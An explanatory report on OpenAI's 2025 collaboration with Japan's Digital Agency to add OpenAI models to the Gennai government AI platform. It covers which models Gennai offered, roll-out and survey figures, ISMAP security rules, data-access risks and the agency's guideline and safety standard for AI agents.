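# OpenAI's collaboration with Japan's Digital Agency on government use of AI

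## What OpenAI and the Digital Agency announced

On 2 October 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Japan's Digital Agency announced that they would work together on using generative AI in government. The government set up the Digital Agency in 2021 to run the digital systems that its ministries share. The agency is also responsible for getting officials to use AI, and its own staff do so through Gennai, a platform it runs. The main plan they announced was to add a service based on OpenAI's large language models to Gennai. A large language model, or "model" for short, is a system that learns from large amounts of text to write, summarise, translate and answer questions.

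Gennai was then five months old. The agency built it in-house and opened it to all of its roughly 1,200 employees in May 2025, and about 950 of them used it in the first three months, according to the agency's report on staff use, *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025). Some of its applications were for work specific to government, such as searching past answers to questions in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and researching laws and regulations. *Government AI GENAI*, the agency's official web page for the platform, traces the name to "generative AI" and describes Gennai as the first step in Government AI, a shared infrastructure meant to let officials use AI safely.

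OpenAI and the technology group SoftBank also formed a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, to supply Japanese companies with an AI system called Crystal intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Japan and OpenAI team up for public sector AI innovation*.

### The two statements

OpenAI (2025) published a short statement in English. The Digital Agency published its own statement only in Japanese. Its English page has just a title, "Digital Agency collaborates with OpenAI to advance Government AI", and a notice directing readers to the original. *デジタル庁、職員向け「源内」にOpenAIの最先端LLMを活用したサービスを追加へ* (2026), an AI-written article from AiSeek, summarizes the Japanese text. It is based on the October 2025 release and does not report a second deal, although AiSeek dated it November 2026.

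This machine summary is weak evidence for exact wording, but it agrees on the plans for Gennai and for joint applications with *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025), a report that the Japanese news agency Jiji Press sent out on the day of the announcement. The Japan Times also ran it.

| Item | Digital Agency (from AiSeek) | OpenAI | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models in Gennai | Will add a service for the agency's own staff | Agency will make Gennai, "powered by" OpenAI's technology, available to government employees | Decided |
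| Applications for government | Will explore joint development and trials | No mention of joint development | To be explored |
| Security | Will ensure suitable security as ministries take up services | Will explore ways to support secure government AI, including pursuit of ISMAP certification | Intention, no date |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Both want to spread it beyond the G7; OpenAI will lend support | Has contributed to a monitoring pilot | Shared aim |

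### An addition to Gennai

The agency decided only to add an OpenAI service to Gennai, a platform it already ran, so that its employees could use the service directly in their work. AiSeek points out that this did not commit any other ministry to OpenAI's services, even though the agency was preparing to offer Gennai to all of them.

OpenAI described the same decision differently. It called Gennai "a new AI tool powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology" and said its users were "government employees", a far larger group than the staff of one agency. Gennai was not new, since most of the agency's staff had tried it by the end of July, and it did not depend on OpenAI. In slides on usage between May and July 2025, the Digital Agency (2026) listed "Gemini Playground" among the ten applications with the most users. This is a chat tool with web search whose name suggests that it uses Google's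 Gemini models. Jiji Press also reported that the agency already used interactive AI tools from other American technology firms.

"Powered by" could describe only the new service, but some readers took it more broadly. Digital Watch called Gennai "an AI tool powered by OpenAI" without mentioning that the platform already existed. The trade site MEA Tech Watch, in *Japan’s Digital Agency Partners with OpenAI to Advance Generative AI in Government* (2025), came closer to the agency's version by reporting that the agency already ran around 20 applications. But it also reported that officials would get ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not name in its statement. An OpenAI model inside a government platform differs from ChatGPT because the agency designs the application around the model and controls who may use it.

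OpenAI's models were not entirely new to the government either. Slides from the Digital Agency (2025) give examples of the models ministries could use in October 2025 on the Government Cloud, the set of approved commercial cloud services on which Gennai and other government systems run. The examples included OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud and two of its open-weight models, which anyone can download, through Oracle's. Models from Anthropic and Google were also listed. So the agency could probably have put an OpenAI model into Gennai without announcing a collaboration with OpenAI. It is unclear what else the collaboration was meant to add, such as newer models or technical help. The agency promised only OpenAI's "most advanced" models, in AiSeek's rendering.

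The agency's reason for choosing OpenAI is also poorly documented. MEA Tech Watch reported that the agency chose OpenAI's systems for their strong results across evaluation metrics and was still considering Japanese-made models for later use. The site gave no source for this, and OpenAI did not give this reason in its own statement.

### Joint applications and the timetable

The plan to build applications together was much less firm. According to AiSeek, the agency and OpenAI agreed to consider developing generative AI applications for public bodies and testing them in use. The aim was to make administration more efficient and reform how civil servants work. The agency did not specify any application or a start date for trials. OpenAI's statement did not mention joint development and referred more loosely to a collaboration "to explore how generative AI can be used safely and effectively".

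Jiji Press described this item inconsistently. It first reported that the agency was "considering joint development" of an application, which fits AiSeek's summary. A few lines later, it wrote of AI services "which will be co-developed with OpenAI", presenting a possibility as a plan.

Jiji Press also reported that the agency would encourage other government bodies to adopt the services from fiscal 2026 at the earliest, and would make them available once it had ensured "a certain level of security". The Japanese government's fiscal year starts in April, so the earliest possible date was April 2026. AiSeek found no start date in the agency's release, so the date Jiji reported may have come from a briefing or from the agency's existing plans for Gennai as a whole.

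Gennai itself kept to roughly that schedule. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials should be able to use it from May 2026, an instruction reproduced in the Digital Agency's roll-out slides, *今後のガバメントAI 源内 の展開* (2026). By 29 May 2026 about 100,000 officials had access, and the Digital Agency (2026) planned to add about 80,000 more from June. These figures count people with access to the platform, not people who could use a service from OpenAI, so they don't show whether the October plan went ahead.

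The security condition explains why OpenAI brought up the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP), under which the Japanese government assesses and lists cloud services that it may buy. Jiji Press reported that OpenAI "plans to obtain" the certification. OpenAI itself said more cautiously that it would "actively explore initiatives" for secure government AI, "including pursuing" ISMAP, and set no deadline. Jiji Press did not report whether certification was the level of security the agency had in mind for other ministries or only one way of reaching it.

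### The Hiroshima AI Process

The remaining item, on the Hiroshima AI Process, had little to do with Gennai. The process is a framework of principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began it in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Spreading it was already Japanese policy, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has set out plans to promote the code of conduct through the G7, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and a "Friends Group" of supporting countries.

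According to AiSeek, the agency and OpenAI shared the aim of extending the framework to governments outside the G7, including Asian countries and emerging economies, and to companies, academics and civil society. OpenAI confirmed that it would support this as a private company. The agency did not set a target number of countries or name any task for OpenAI, so it would be hard to judge later whether the two had kept to this aim.

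OpenAI focused mostly on its past involvement, writing that it had taken part in a pilot scheme, set up by the OECD and the G7, to monitor how the framework is applied. It described the framework's purpose but did not explain what it had contributed to the pilot. For the future, it promised in general terms to keep giving priority to safety, transparency and international cooperation. The subtitle of its statement nevertheless gives "promoting International AI Governance" as much prominence as AI in public services.

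Both sides benefited from this part of the announcement and gave up little. The agency gained a prominent American developer's backing for a Japanese diplomatic project, and OpenAI could present itself as supporting the host government's rules. But the code of conduct concerns the development of advanced AI in general and did not set any terms for Japanese officials' use of OpenAI's models.

### Terms that neither partner stated

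Going by OpenAI's statement, AiSeek's summary and the Jiji Press report, neither partner gave a price, a duration, a model name or an expected number of users. They also did not say whether the arrangement was exclusive, although the agency's use of other American firms' tools suggests that it was not.

The missing model name and start date matter more than the missing price, which press releases often leave out. Without a named model and a start date, there is no clear way to check whether the promised addition to Gennai has been delivered. Either a brief trial of an older model with a few dozen staff or a permanent service for the whole agency could count.

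Neither OpenAI nor the Digital Agency mentioned a contract or a signed memorandum. The agency's Gennai page lists the October release but no agreement with OpenAI. For Japanese-made models, the page lists a public call for applications in December 2025 and the results in March 2026, but it lists no equivalent for OpenAI's service. A contract may still exist, since procurement records can include purchases that never appear in a press release. If the agency obtained OpenAI's models through a cloud provider it already used, it may not have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI.

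OpenAI has signed documents with other public bodies, including two in Asia. South Korea's science ministry announced on 1 October 2025, the day before the Digital Agency's announcement, that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the company (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Science and ICT and OpenAI Sign MOU*). Japan's AI Safety Institute, which works on how to evaluate AI systems, signed a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Its announcement, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), gives the document's title, the date and the OpenAI entity that signed.

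On the same day, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said that OpenAI would give certain Japanese financial institutions access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, "as set out in a memorandum" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

The AI Safety Institute's signed memorandum provides a formal record of who agreed to what, but it commits the two sides only to exchange views and explore cooperation. That commitment is no firmer than the Digital Agency's plan for joint applications and weaker than its decision to add a service to Gennai.

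OpenAI's agreement with the United States government has more concrete terms. OpenAI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced the multi-year agreement in September 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* lists a licence fee of $0, instead of the usual $15 per user per month, and a 50% discount on usage. The Japanese announcement came almost a year earlier and concerned a service that did not yet exist, so there may have been no such figures to give.

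## How Gennai works and whose models it runs

### The parts of the platform

Gennai is a website where officials can open more than 40 AI applications from their work computers. Its code started as Generative AI Use Cases (GenU), an open-source project from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The Digital Agency said in September 2026 slides that it had adapted GenU and added functions for Gennai. The site now includes tools for managing teams and applications, and developers can build an app as a separate service and connect it to the site.

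The agency wants to keep these parts independent to avoid being locked into one product. Adding OpenAI would therefore mean connecting one more model or app, which should take modest engineering work, though security approval is a separate matter.

Some of the apps are ordinary office tools, such as chat, translation, transcription, image generation and suggestions for Excel formulas. Others are for administrative work, including searching past Diet answers, looking up subsidies, proofreading text against the government's style rules and answering questions about the travel expenses system. One app in the Digital Agency's May 2026 list converts "god Excel" files into plain tables. The nickname refers to spreadsheets that people lay out for visual effect and that software struggles to read. The app for sorting public comments began as a service that the agency ran for other ministries. The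 agency reported in February 2026 that it had used AI to sort 38,000 comments for the land ministry.

The apps can also draw on government documents, so that answers do not depend only on a model's training data. Some of these documents, such as examination manuals and commentaries on laws, belong to a single ministry. Others form datasets shared across the whole government, for which the agency is collecting an estimated 18 million pages, including the official gazette from May 1947 onwards.

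The models run on the Government Cloud, outside the website. In November 2025 the Digital Agency listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the cloud's providers, with Japan's Sakura Internet preparing to join in April 2026. When an official submits a request, the app sends text to a model on one of these clouds and displays the output.

On 24 April 2026 the agency published part of Gennai's code under a licence that allows free commercial use. Local governments and companies can use it to build similar platforms, and a ministry can run its own copy instead of the one the agency hosts. The open code also makes it easier to change the company that maintains the website. A second version, planned for about February 2027, should add tools for AI agents and a template for running models on Sakura's cloud. Neither version includes the models or the shared datasets, so anyone who uses the code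 still has to obtain a model separately.

### A legal question, step by step

In a summer 2025 survey of agency staff, one employee described using Lawsy, the legal research app, to draft a ministerial ordinance. The employee asked it how a particular matter could be worded as an article, and on what grounds.

To use Lawsy, an official signs in through the staff portal, opens the app and types a question in everyday language. The app then looks up legislation. The Digital Agency's description of Lawsy mentions e-LAWS, the government's system for legislative data. Apps of this kind on the Government Cloud typically search stored documents for relevant passages and send them to a model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Lawsy probably works this way too, since the agency says it consults laws and shows the basis for its answers.

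A model then writes a detailed report. It is unclear whose model this is, because the agency names the models in its chat app but not the one in Lawsy.

The official still has to check the result. The agency's design principles require people to take part in the work and not just accept what the AI produces. Some staff complained that Gennai presented incorrect answers as fact, or made mistakes even when they pointed it to a specific source. These complaints were about Gennai in general, and several employees praised Lawsy as an introduction to unfamiliar areas of law. But reading the articles cited in a legal report would expose only a misquotation, so officials need a different check to find relevant laws that the search missed.

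The app that searches past Diet answers has a similar weakness. One employee pointed out that some minutes appear online more than a month after a committee meets, so an official who relies on the app alone could miss what a minister told the Diet last week, which may be the answer that matters most. The app does allow more flexible searches. With an ordinary keyword search, officials have to keep changing and rearranging their terms, according to the Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026). Another employee valued the links and dates in the app's results.

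### The models on offer, by date

Chat was by far the most popular app in the agency's 2025 trial, with 717 users in three months. The agency has regularly named the models that staff can choose in Chat.

| Date of list | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Nova Lite | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | Digital Agency |
| October 2025 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Digital Agency |
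| 20 February 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | Digital Agency |
| March 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | Digital Agency |
| 29 May 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | Digital Agency |

The March 2026 list comes from the September slides. For the same month, the agency's May slides also list a fourth option, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perhaps the agency later removed that model and forgot to change the date. Either way, the September slides are not good evidence of what officials could use in September.

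In summer 2025, several employees complained that Gennai's models were old, and some compared them unfavourably with the AI they used at home. By October, the month of the OpenAI announcement, the agency had already put newer Anthropic models into the chat app. OpenAI's "most advanced" models would have been another way to address the complaints.

Amazon's cloud is probably part of the reason for this choice, though the agency does not give it as a reason. The Government Cloud offered the Claude 4.5 models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and Gennai's website was developed from Amazon's code.

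Government developers could build with the OpenAI models that Microsoft and Oracle offered on the Government Cloud, but this doesn't show that Gennai ran them. Microsoft's example, GPT-4o, dated from 2024, so it fell short of the cutting-edge model that the agency had promised. The agency said it was looking into ways to offer the latest models as soon as they came out.

The chat lists do not cover everything in Gennai. Google never appeared on them, but 201 employees used the "Gemini Playground" search tool between May and July 2025. No app of that name is in the February or May 2026 lists. A translation app uses PLaMo, a model from the Japanese company Preferred Networks. For many other apps, including the image generator, the agency does not name a model. An OpenAI model could be running in one of those apps, or the agency could have given its staff an OpenAI service separately from Gennai.

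There is no evidence of either. None of the dated lists includes an OpenAI model. The agency has also named the contractors for most of its 4.4 billion yen programme to expand Government AI, including KDDI, NTT Data and TOPPAN, but not OpenAI. OpenAI's absence from the named contractors is weaker evidence, because the agency could buy access to a model through a cloud provider without naming the model's developer as a contractor.

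The promised addition to Gennai remains undocumented more than a year after the announcement. There is fairly strong evidence that it had not launched in the chat app by the end of May 2026, but there is no later list to show whether it has launched since.

### From one agency to the whole government

Digital Agency staff used Gennai more than 65,000 times between May and July 2025, or about 70 times per user, but use was uneven. The agency counted 184 people who used it at least 100 times and 178 who used it fewer than five times. Half of the staff at division-director level did not use it.

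The weekly figures are also less impressive than the total. Between 292 and 385 people used Gennai in any one week, or between a quarter and a third of the staff. Weekly uses fell from a peak of 6,907 in late May to 3,916 in the week of 21 July. The agency said staff transfers, busy periods and changes to the site might have affected the numbers. It nevertheless concluded that generative AI was indispensable to public administration. The usage figures alone cannot support this conclusion because they don't measure the quality of the resulting work.

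Other ministries began a trial in January 2026. The agency lists 19 participating bodies, but the trial involved only several hundred people in all, according to AiSeek's *「源内」、全府省庁約18万人を対象に大規模実証へ* (2026), another machine-written summary. The prime minister had set a target of 100,000 officials, but the agency planned to include about 130,000 people in its February slides and about 180,000 in March.

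The large trial officially started on 28 May 2026. The first 100,000 officials could use Gennai almost at once, because the agency had been connecting ministries since March. The agriculture and environment ministries and the National Police Agency were among the first, and the finance and foreign ministries followed in May. The defence, health and economy ministries had to wait until June or later. The trial also includes bodies outside the ministries, such as the Supreme Court.

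It is unclear whether all 180,000 officials now have access. In its September slides, the agency wrote that it had rolled out Gennai for 180,000 officials since May. But in early November, a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026), still described access for all of them as a plan for the current fiscal year. The figure is best read as the size of the trial, and the number of people who use Gennai is certainly smaller.

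From fiscal 2027, ministries are supposed to pay for Gennai from their own budgets. Their willingness to pay should be a better test of its value than the number of accounts.

### Agents and Diet answers

On 20 October 2026 the agency opened an environment for AI agents, systems in which a model works towards a goal through a series of steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running code. It also issued a safety standard for their use.

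The agency had described two such tools in its September slides. Agent Chat extends the normal chat app and lets officials without technical training give an agent several tasks at once. Gennai Kobo, or "Gennai workshop", gives each user a personal server, where an agent can chain tens or hundreds of steps and build working software prototypes.

Officials can also turn a procedure into a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can follow. A skill might contain the order of steps, the decision criteria, the documents to consult and the exceptions. The agency hopes that skills will preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when experienced officials leave. It plans a library for sharing them between ministries by the end of the fiscal year. Sharing could spread mistakes as well as good practice if ministries don't carefully review the skills they borrow.

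The agency compared Agent Chat to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and the paid version of ChatGPT, and Gennai Kobo to Anthropic's Claude Code. These comparisons describe what the tools can do and do not establish which company's models they use.

Another new app is planned to help officials draft ministers' answers in the Diet. Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, told an upper house committee in April 2026 that the government would use AI for this work to reduce the burden on officials, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. The app is meant to go further than the existing search tool by analysing the question, finding supporting material, writing a draft and checking it for contradictions.

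The agency released a prototype on 29 October, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026); 日本時事新聞 gives the date as 30 October. A group of 102 officials from 16 ministries, all experienced in the work, has been evaluating it. Officials must check each draft against its sources, past answers and government policy. They remain responsible for policy judgements and the final wording, while ministers remain responsible for what they tell the Diet. The agency plans a full launch for the ordinary Diet session starting in January 2027.

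The Digital Agency and OpenAI said they might develop this kind of application together. But the agency names NTT Docomo Business as the contractor, and AiSeek's account of the prototype does not mention OpenAI.

### The first user survey

The agency published its first survey of users across government on 30 October 2026. It had collected answers through an online form between 21 August and 18 September, before the agent tools arrived. Of the 6,439 respondents, 2,467 were from headquarters and 3,972 from regional offices.

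The main survey results cover only the 3,078 people who used Gennai at least once a week. According to 日本時事新聞, 71.7% of them were satisfied with it, 54.4% said it saved them at least an hour a week, and the agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours. These users made up less than half of the respondents, and people who use a tool every week are more likely to find it useful.

| How often respondents used Gennai | People | Share of all respondents |
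| --- | --- | --- |
| At least once a week | 3,078 | 47.8% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26.2% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5.0% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21.0% |

The agency's figure of 31.2% for people who used Gennai rarely or never excludes those who had not registered. Including them raises the share to 52.2%.

The estimate of time saved is also rough. Respondents chose a range, such as one to three hours, and the agency counted the midpoint. It treated "10 hours or more" as exactly 10, and "almost no change" and "don't know" as zero. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the result looks more precise than it is because it is based on people's impressions rather than measurements of how long the work took. If the less frequent users saved no time, the average across all respondents would be about 0.9 hours a week.

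The survey results are also hard to generalise to the whole government. Respondents make up less than 4% of the 180,000 officials in the trial, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The bias could go either way, since the survey reached many people who did not use Gennai.

The responses about problems are probably more useful than the satisfaction score. Among the weekly users, 949 had come across inaccurate or unreliable answers and 627 had spent time correcting or reworking the output. Among those who rarely or never used Gennai, 1,166 did not know how to use it, which training could fix. Another 925 saw no need for it in their work, which will be harder to change.

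Another 994 said they regularly used a different AI service. 日本時事新聞 does not name these services. Some could be OpenAI's, but they could equally be Microsoft's, Google's or a ministry's own system.

None of these figures measures the performance of OpenAI's models. The published results cover Gennai as a whole, with no breakdown by model, and the chat models on the most recent lists before the survey all came from Amazon and Anthropic. Even if some app used an OpenAI model, a satisfied user might have been judging the search function, the convenience of the site or the chance to use AI at work. The agency plans a second survey for around January 2027 on the effect of the agent tools. That survey will not be able to separate the suppliers' contributions either, unless it also records which models people used.

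## The security conditions for a foreign AI service

Japanese ministries may use foreign AI services, but whether they may enter a given piece of information depends on how sensitive it is and on whether the service, or the cloud it runs on, has passed a government security assessment. The main assessment scheme is ISMAP, which OpenAI said in October 2025 it would explore joining.

### How a service gets onto the ISMAP list

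In 2018 the government told ministries to consider cloud services first when building a system. The internal affairs ministry explained in *政府情報システムのためのセキュリティ評価制度（ISMAP）について* (2020) that the government then needed a common way to check the security of those services. The rules for ISMAP, the government's security assessment system, took effect in June 2020.

In *ISMAP Never Says "Keep the Data in Japan"*, Hamamoto (2026) examined those rules clause by clause. Hamamoto's company sells AI platforms to businesses, but the article gives clause numbers that readers can check. The national cyber office, the Digital Agency, and the internal affairs and economy ministries share responsibility for the scheme, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency runs it day to day.

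A provider starts with ISMAP's control standard, a catalogue of security measures that draws on international standards and a US government catalogue. According to *セキュリティ統制のカタログ化の例*, the measures include keeping an inventory of assets and making employees return the organisation's property when they leave. The provider then writes a "statement of assertion" that identifies the service it wants to register and the controls it has in place.

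An independent audit firm approved by ISMAP does the assessment, according to Microsoft's *ISMAP overview*. ISMAP's rules provide for audits of how the controls are designed and how well they operate. The auditor must date its report within three months of the end of the audit period, and the provider must apply within a month of the report's date. The application must be in Japanese and disclose the company's ownership, the risk that foreign laws could apply to customers' data and, since April 2025, information on generative AI. A listing is temporary, and the provider needs a new audit to renew it.

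A separate list, ISMAP-LIU, covers online software for low-risk work. Applicants submit an internal audit report instead of an external one, but ministries must also assess how much harm a failure could cause.

Under the Digital Agency's guideline on generative AI, ministries should in principle choose from these lists when they buy a cloud service for confidential information. The guideline also restricts services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms, such as consumer chatbots. Officials may not normally enter confidential information into these services, although a ministry's information security officer can approve an exception. Even for non-confidential work, someone must approve the purpose and the users in advance, and the ministry must track the use.

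An unlisted service is therefore not banned, but it is of little use for much of officials' work. A listed service must still meet the guideline's other requirements.

### OpenAI's status under ISMAP

As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any OpenAI service has been added to the list since the October 2025 announcement. Hamamoto counted 103 services on the main list on 6 September 2026 but did not say whether any were OpenAI's.

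OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated on 28 July, suggests that OpenAI had no ISMAP listing at that time. The page shows which products meet each of several security frameworks, and ISMAP is not among them. It does include a certification programme run by the state of Texas, so OpenAI would probably have included Japan's national programme if one of its products had qualified. OpenAI could have registered a service after July, however. By comparison, OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, through which developers use its models, had obtained "Moderate" authorisation under FedRAMP, the US federal government's programme for assessing cloud services.

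### Buying from OpenAI or through a cloud provider

OpenAI may not need an ISMAP listing for Japanese officials to use its models. A footnote in the second version of the guideline covers cloud companies that offer other developers' models on their own AI platforms. If a company includes the platform in its ISMAP registration and applies its security controls to the data, the service normally meets ISMAP's requirements. The individual models do not need to be registered.

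This is practical because cloud companies add models much faster than auditors could assess them. But the registration has to cover the platform, and a buyer cannot assume it does just because the cloud company is on the list. Only 37 of the 103 services Hamamoto counted had published any information on generative AI.

The two routes compare as follows. The cloud column describes the Government Cloud, which includes Microsoft Azure.

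| | Bought directly from OpenAI | Through the Government Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing needed for confidential information | OpenAI's own service, in principle | The cloud provider's AI platform |
| Contract | Public body and OpenAI | Digital Agency and cloud provider, under Japanese law |
| Storage | Japan, if an eligible customer chooses it | Japan |
| Processing | No option to keep it in Japan, as of 2025 | Japan |
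| New models | Probably sooner, but no published timetable for Japan | Depends on the provider; Azure's example in October 2025 was GPT-4o |

The difference in processing matters most for Gennai. OpenAI lets business customers store conversations, uploaded files and generated images in Japan, and API customers can do the same if OpenAI has approved them for advanced data controls. According to a 2025 VentureBeat article, the option covered only "data at rest", although the article had earlier described it as a choice of where to "store and process" data. At the time, OpenAI offered a guaranteed location for processing requests only in the United States.

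OpenAI may have extended the option since, but under the 2025 terms a direct purchase would not have met the Digital Agency's requirement that Gennai's processing take place in Japan. This would have been true even with an ISMAP listing.

The cloud route can delay access to new models. In the Digital Agency's November 2025 slides, the example OpenAI model on Azure was older than the Claude models on Amazon's cloud. Azure may have had newer models that the slides left out, but the contrast suggests that any delay depends on the cloud company and the model developer, and is not inevitable on the Government Cloud. The Claude models also required a separate contract, so using a cloud provider does not always remove the extra paperwork.

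For use in Gennai, the cloud route looks easier. An ISMAP listing of its own would matter more if OpenAI wanted to sell ChatGPT Enterprise or its API directly to ministries for confidential work. It could also help with local governments, since not all of them accept a listing for the underlying cloud alone. Nara City told prospective bidders for an AI enquiry service that the language model service itself had to be on the ISMAP list, or they would have to show equivalent security, for example through ISO/IEC 27017, an international standard for cloud services. OpenAI's compliance page lists two other ISO standards but not that one.

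### What Gennai's data rules protect

Officials can enter information up to Confidentiality Level 2 into Gennai. Level 2 is the middle of the government's three levels and covers material that is not public. Each ministry sets its own limits, so one may bar staff from entering a document that another allows.

The Digital Agency sets out the main protections in its design principles for the Gennai platform. Gennai processes and stores data in Japan, and contracts must prohibit using officials' inputs and outputs to train or improve the models. This information comes from the agency's descriptions of the terms rather than from the contracts themselves.

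The ban on training addresses the risk that a model trained on an unpublished policy draft could later reproduce parts of it for someone outside the government. The ban still allows the provider to process the draft when answering an official's request, which the service requires.

Encryption protects stored documents if someone copies the files without the key. According to the agency's November 2025 slides, designated managers control the keys and users undergo strict identity checks. The slides also describe access logs and separate environments for different government systems. The AI services on the Government Cloud do not permanently store the data that applications send them.

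These measures protect less against mistakes inside an application. The agency warns that each application has to manage access rights and check the model's answers itself. If a search tool gives an official access to the wrong folder, the model could summarise a confidential document for that person without any data leaving Japan.

Under the guideline, officials who plan a system should record inputs and outputs as well as access, to check for misuse. A copy of a request may therefore remain in the government's logs even if the AI service deletes the request at once, so the logs need the same protection as the original.

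### A legal demand from the United States

Keeping the servers in Japan does not rule out foreign access to the data. The guideline warns that servers abroad are subject to local law and that a foreign government might censor or seize the data on them. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require an American provider to hand over data under its control even when the servers are in another country. This matters for both OpenAI's models on Azure and the Anthropic models that Gennai has offered through Amazon.

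ISMAP does not remove the risk of data being accessed under foreign law. Hamamoto searched the 45 pages of the control standard and found no requirement to keep data in Japan. Providers must tell customers in which countries their data may be stored. They must also assess the risk of foreign legal access when choosing suppliers, and set the location and governing law by contract "where necessary". The public list includes each provider's declarations about these risks. A ministry can check them, but they do not block a demand for data under foreign law.

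The Digital Agency's closest answer, in the same November 2025 slides, is that it has a direct contract with each cloud provider under Japanese law, keeps the data in Japan and controls access to the encryption keys. The slides do not specifically address a demand from the US government.

The agency would have grounds for a claim if a provider broke the contract, but the contract could not override the provider's duties under American law. Encryption is a stronger safeguard for stored data because a provider that cannot use the keys can hand over only unreadable files. It is unclear from the slides whether a provider could ever use the keys, for instance under a court order.

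Encrypting stored files also does not protect a request while a model processes it, since the model ordinarily needs readable text. If the provider does not keep that text afterwards, a later demand can obtain less, but the provider might still capture new requests if a court ordered it to. Access logs might reveal such capture, though probably only afterwards.

The agency seems to recognise part of the gap, as its future plans include research into privacy-enhancing technologies that would protect data without requiring trust in anyone involved. For now, the arrangements considerably reduce the risk of foreign access but still depend on some trust in the provider. The guideline does not apply to systems that handle designated state secrets or sensitive national security information.

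### The guideline on buying and using AI

The government issued the first version of the guideline on 27 May 2025, about four months before the OpenAI announcement. It approved a second version on 12 June 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), and most of the changes took effect on 1 September.

Both versions provide for a chief AI officer in each ministry and an advisory board on advanced uses of AI. Under the current version, the chief AI officer writes the ministry's rules, tracks its AI systems and reports to the board about once a quarter. The board includes specialists who may come from inside or outside government, and Japan's AI Safety Institute assists the board.

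The chief AI officer also decides whether a proposed use is high-risk. A worksheet asks about:

- the work involved, and whether an error could seriously affect people's rights, safety or property, or a company's business
- the users, who may be officials, outside specialists or the general public
- whether someone checks the output before using it

The guideline's examples show that the answers matter more than how advanced the technology is. A tool that sends email replies without an official reading them counts as high-risk even if only one ministry uses it. A search tool that helps the public find services and then sends them to the official page can be low-risk. Most everyday use of Gennai should also be low-risk, provided officials actually check what it produces.

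Ministries have to report likely high-risk projects to the board, which can suggest ways to make them safer. The ministry's own chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI, makes the final decision on the level of risk. The officer could therefore underrate the risk of projects the ministry is keen to launch, although the board can ask for a report on any project.

The guideline also gives ministries checklists for purchases and contracts, which cover topics such as security, data handling and who owns the output. After a major model update, the officials running a system must check its quality, bias, security and cost before offering it to users. These checks apply whichever company supplies the model, so officials might not get a new model on its release day even with a direct purchase from OpenAI.

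### The Gennai standard for AI agents

The second version brings AI agents under the chief AI officers and the advisory board but sets few detailed rules for them. The Digital Agency added more rules when it published the "Gennai standard" on 20 October 2026, with help from the AI Safety Institute. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* that the standard sets separate duties for users, managers in each ministry and Gennai's developers.

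Users may not copy AI output into official documents without checking it. They must verify important facts in original sources and repeat calculations by another method. The standard forbids using unapproved AI services for work, even when they are more convenient. Officials may search for information about a person only when their duties require it, and may not use AI to infer beliefs the person has not expressed.

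The rules for agents reflect the greater damage they can do. An agent with access to files might delete or overwrite them after a badly worded instruction, so users have to back up important files and limit what the agent can reach. Users should not run an operation they do not understand. If something looks wrong, they have to stop the agent at once and tell a manager.

Users must accept a warning before they start using Agent Chat. To use Gennai Kobo, the more powerful tool planned for around December, officials need to pass a literacy check or meet a similar standard, and a manager has to confirm that they may use it.

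The stricter conditions make sense because Kobo can visit websites directly while working through a long series of steps. The standard warns that compromised software, among other things, could cause an unintended leak. An agent could then send confidential text to an outside website even if the model ran entirely in Japan and its developer never trained on the data. Developers have to restrict permissions and keep audit records that nobody can alter, but users are responsible for checking the agent's outside connections before running it.

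## Dependence on American models and the reaction in Japan

### Reaction to the announcement

The OpenAI announcement caused little public debate in Japan. The Japan Times ran the Jiji Press story, six short paragraphs that described the plan without quoting a minister, an opposition politician or a Japanese AI company, and did not treat the agency's use of American tools as a problem. The trade site MEA Tech Watch was more upbeat and wrote that the partnership aimed to make administration significantly more efficient. Opposition parties and Japanese AI developers seem to have offered little direct criticism.

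There was little to criticise yet, because the agency had firmly promised only a service for its own staff. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, also left office on 21 October, less than three weeks later. An AI-written summary of his last press conference, the Digital Agency's *平大臣退任記者会見(令和7年10月21日)* (2025), includes data use and AI regulation among his priorities for his successor, but not the work with OpenAI.

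The quiet response does not mean approval. Later objections about copyright and Japan's spending on foreign technology also apply to OpenAI, though they were not about the Gennai plan.

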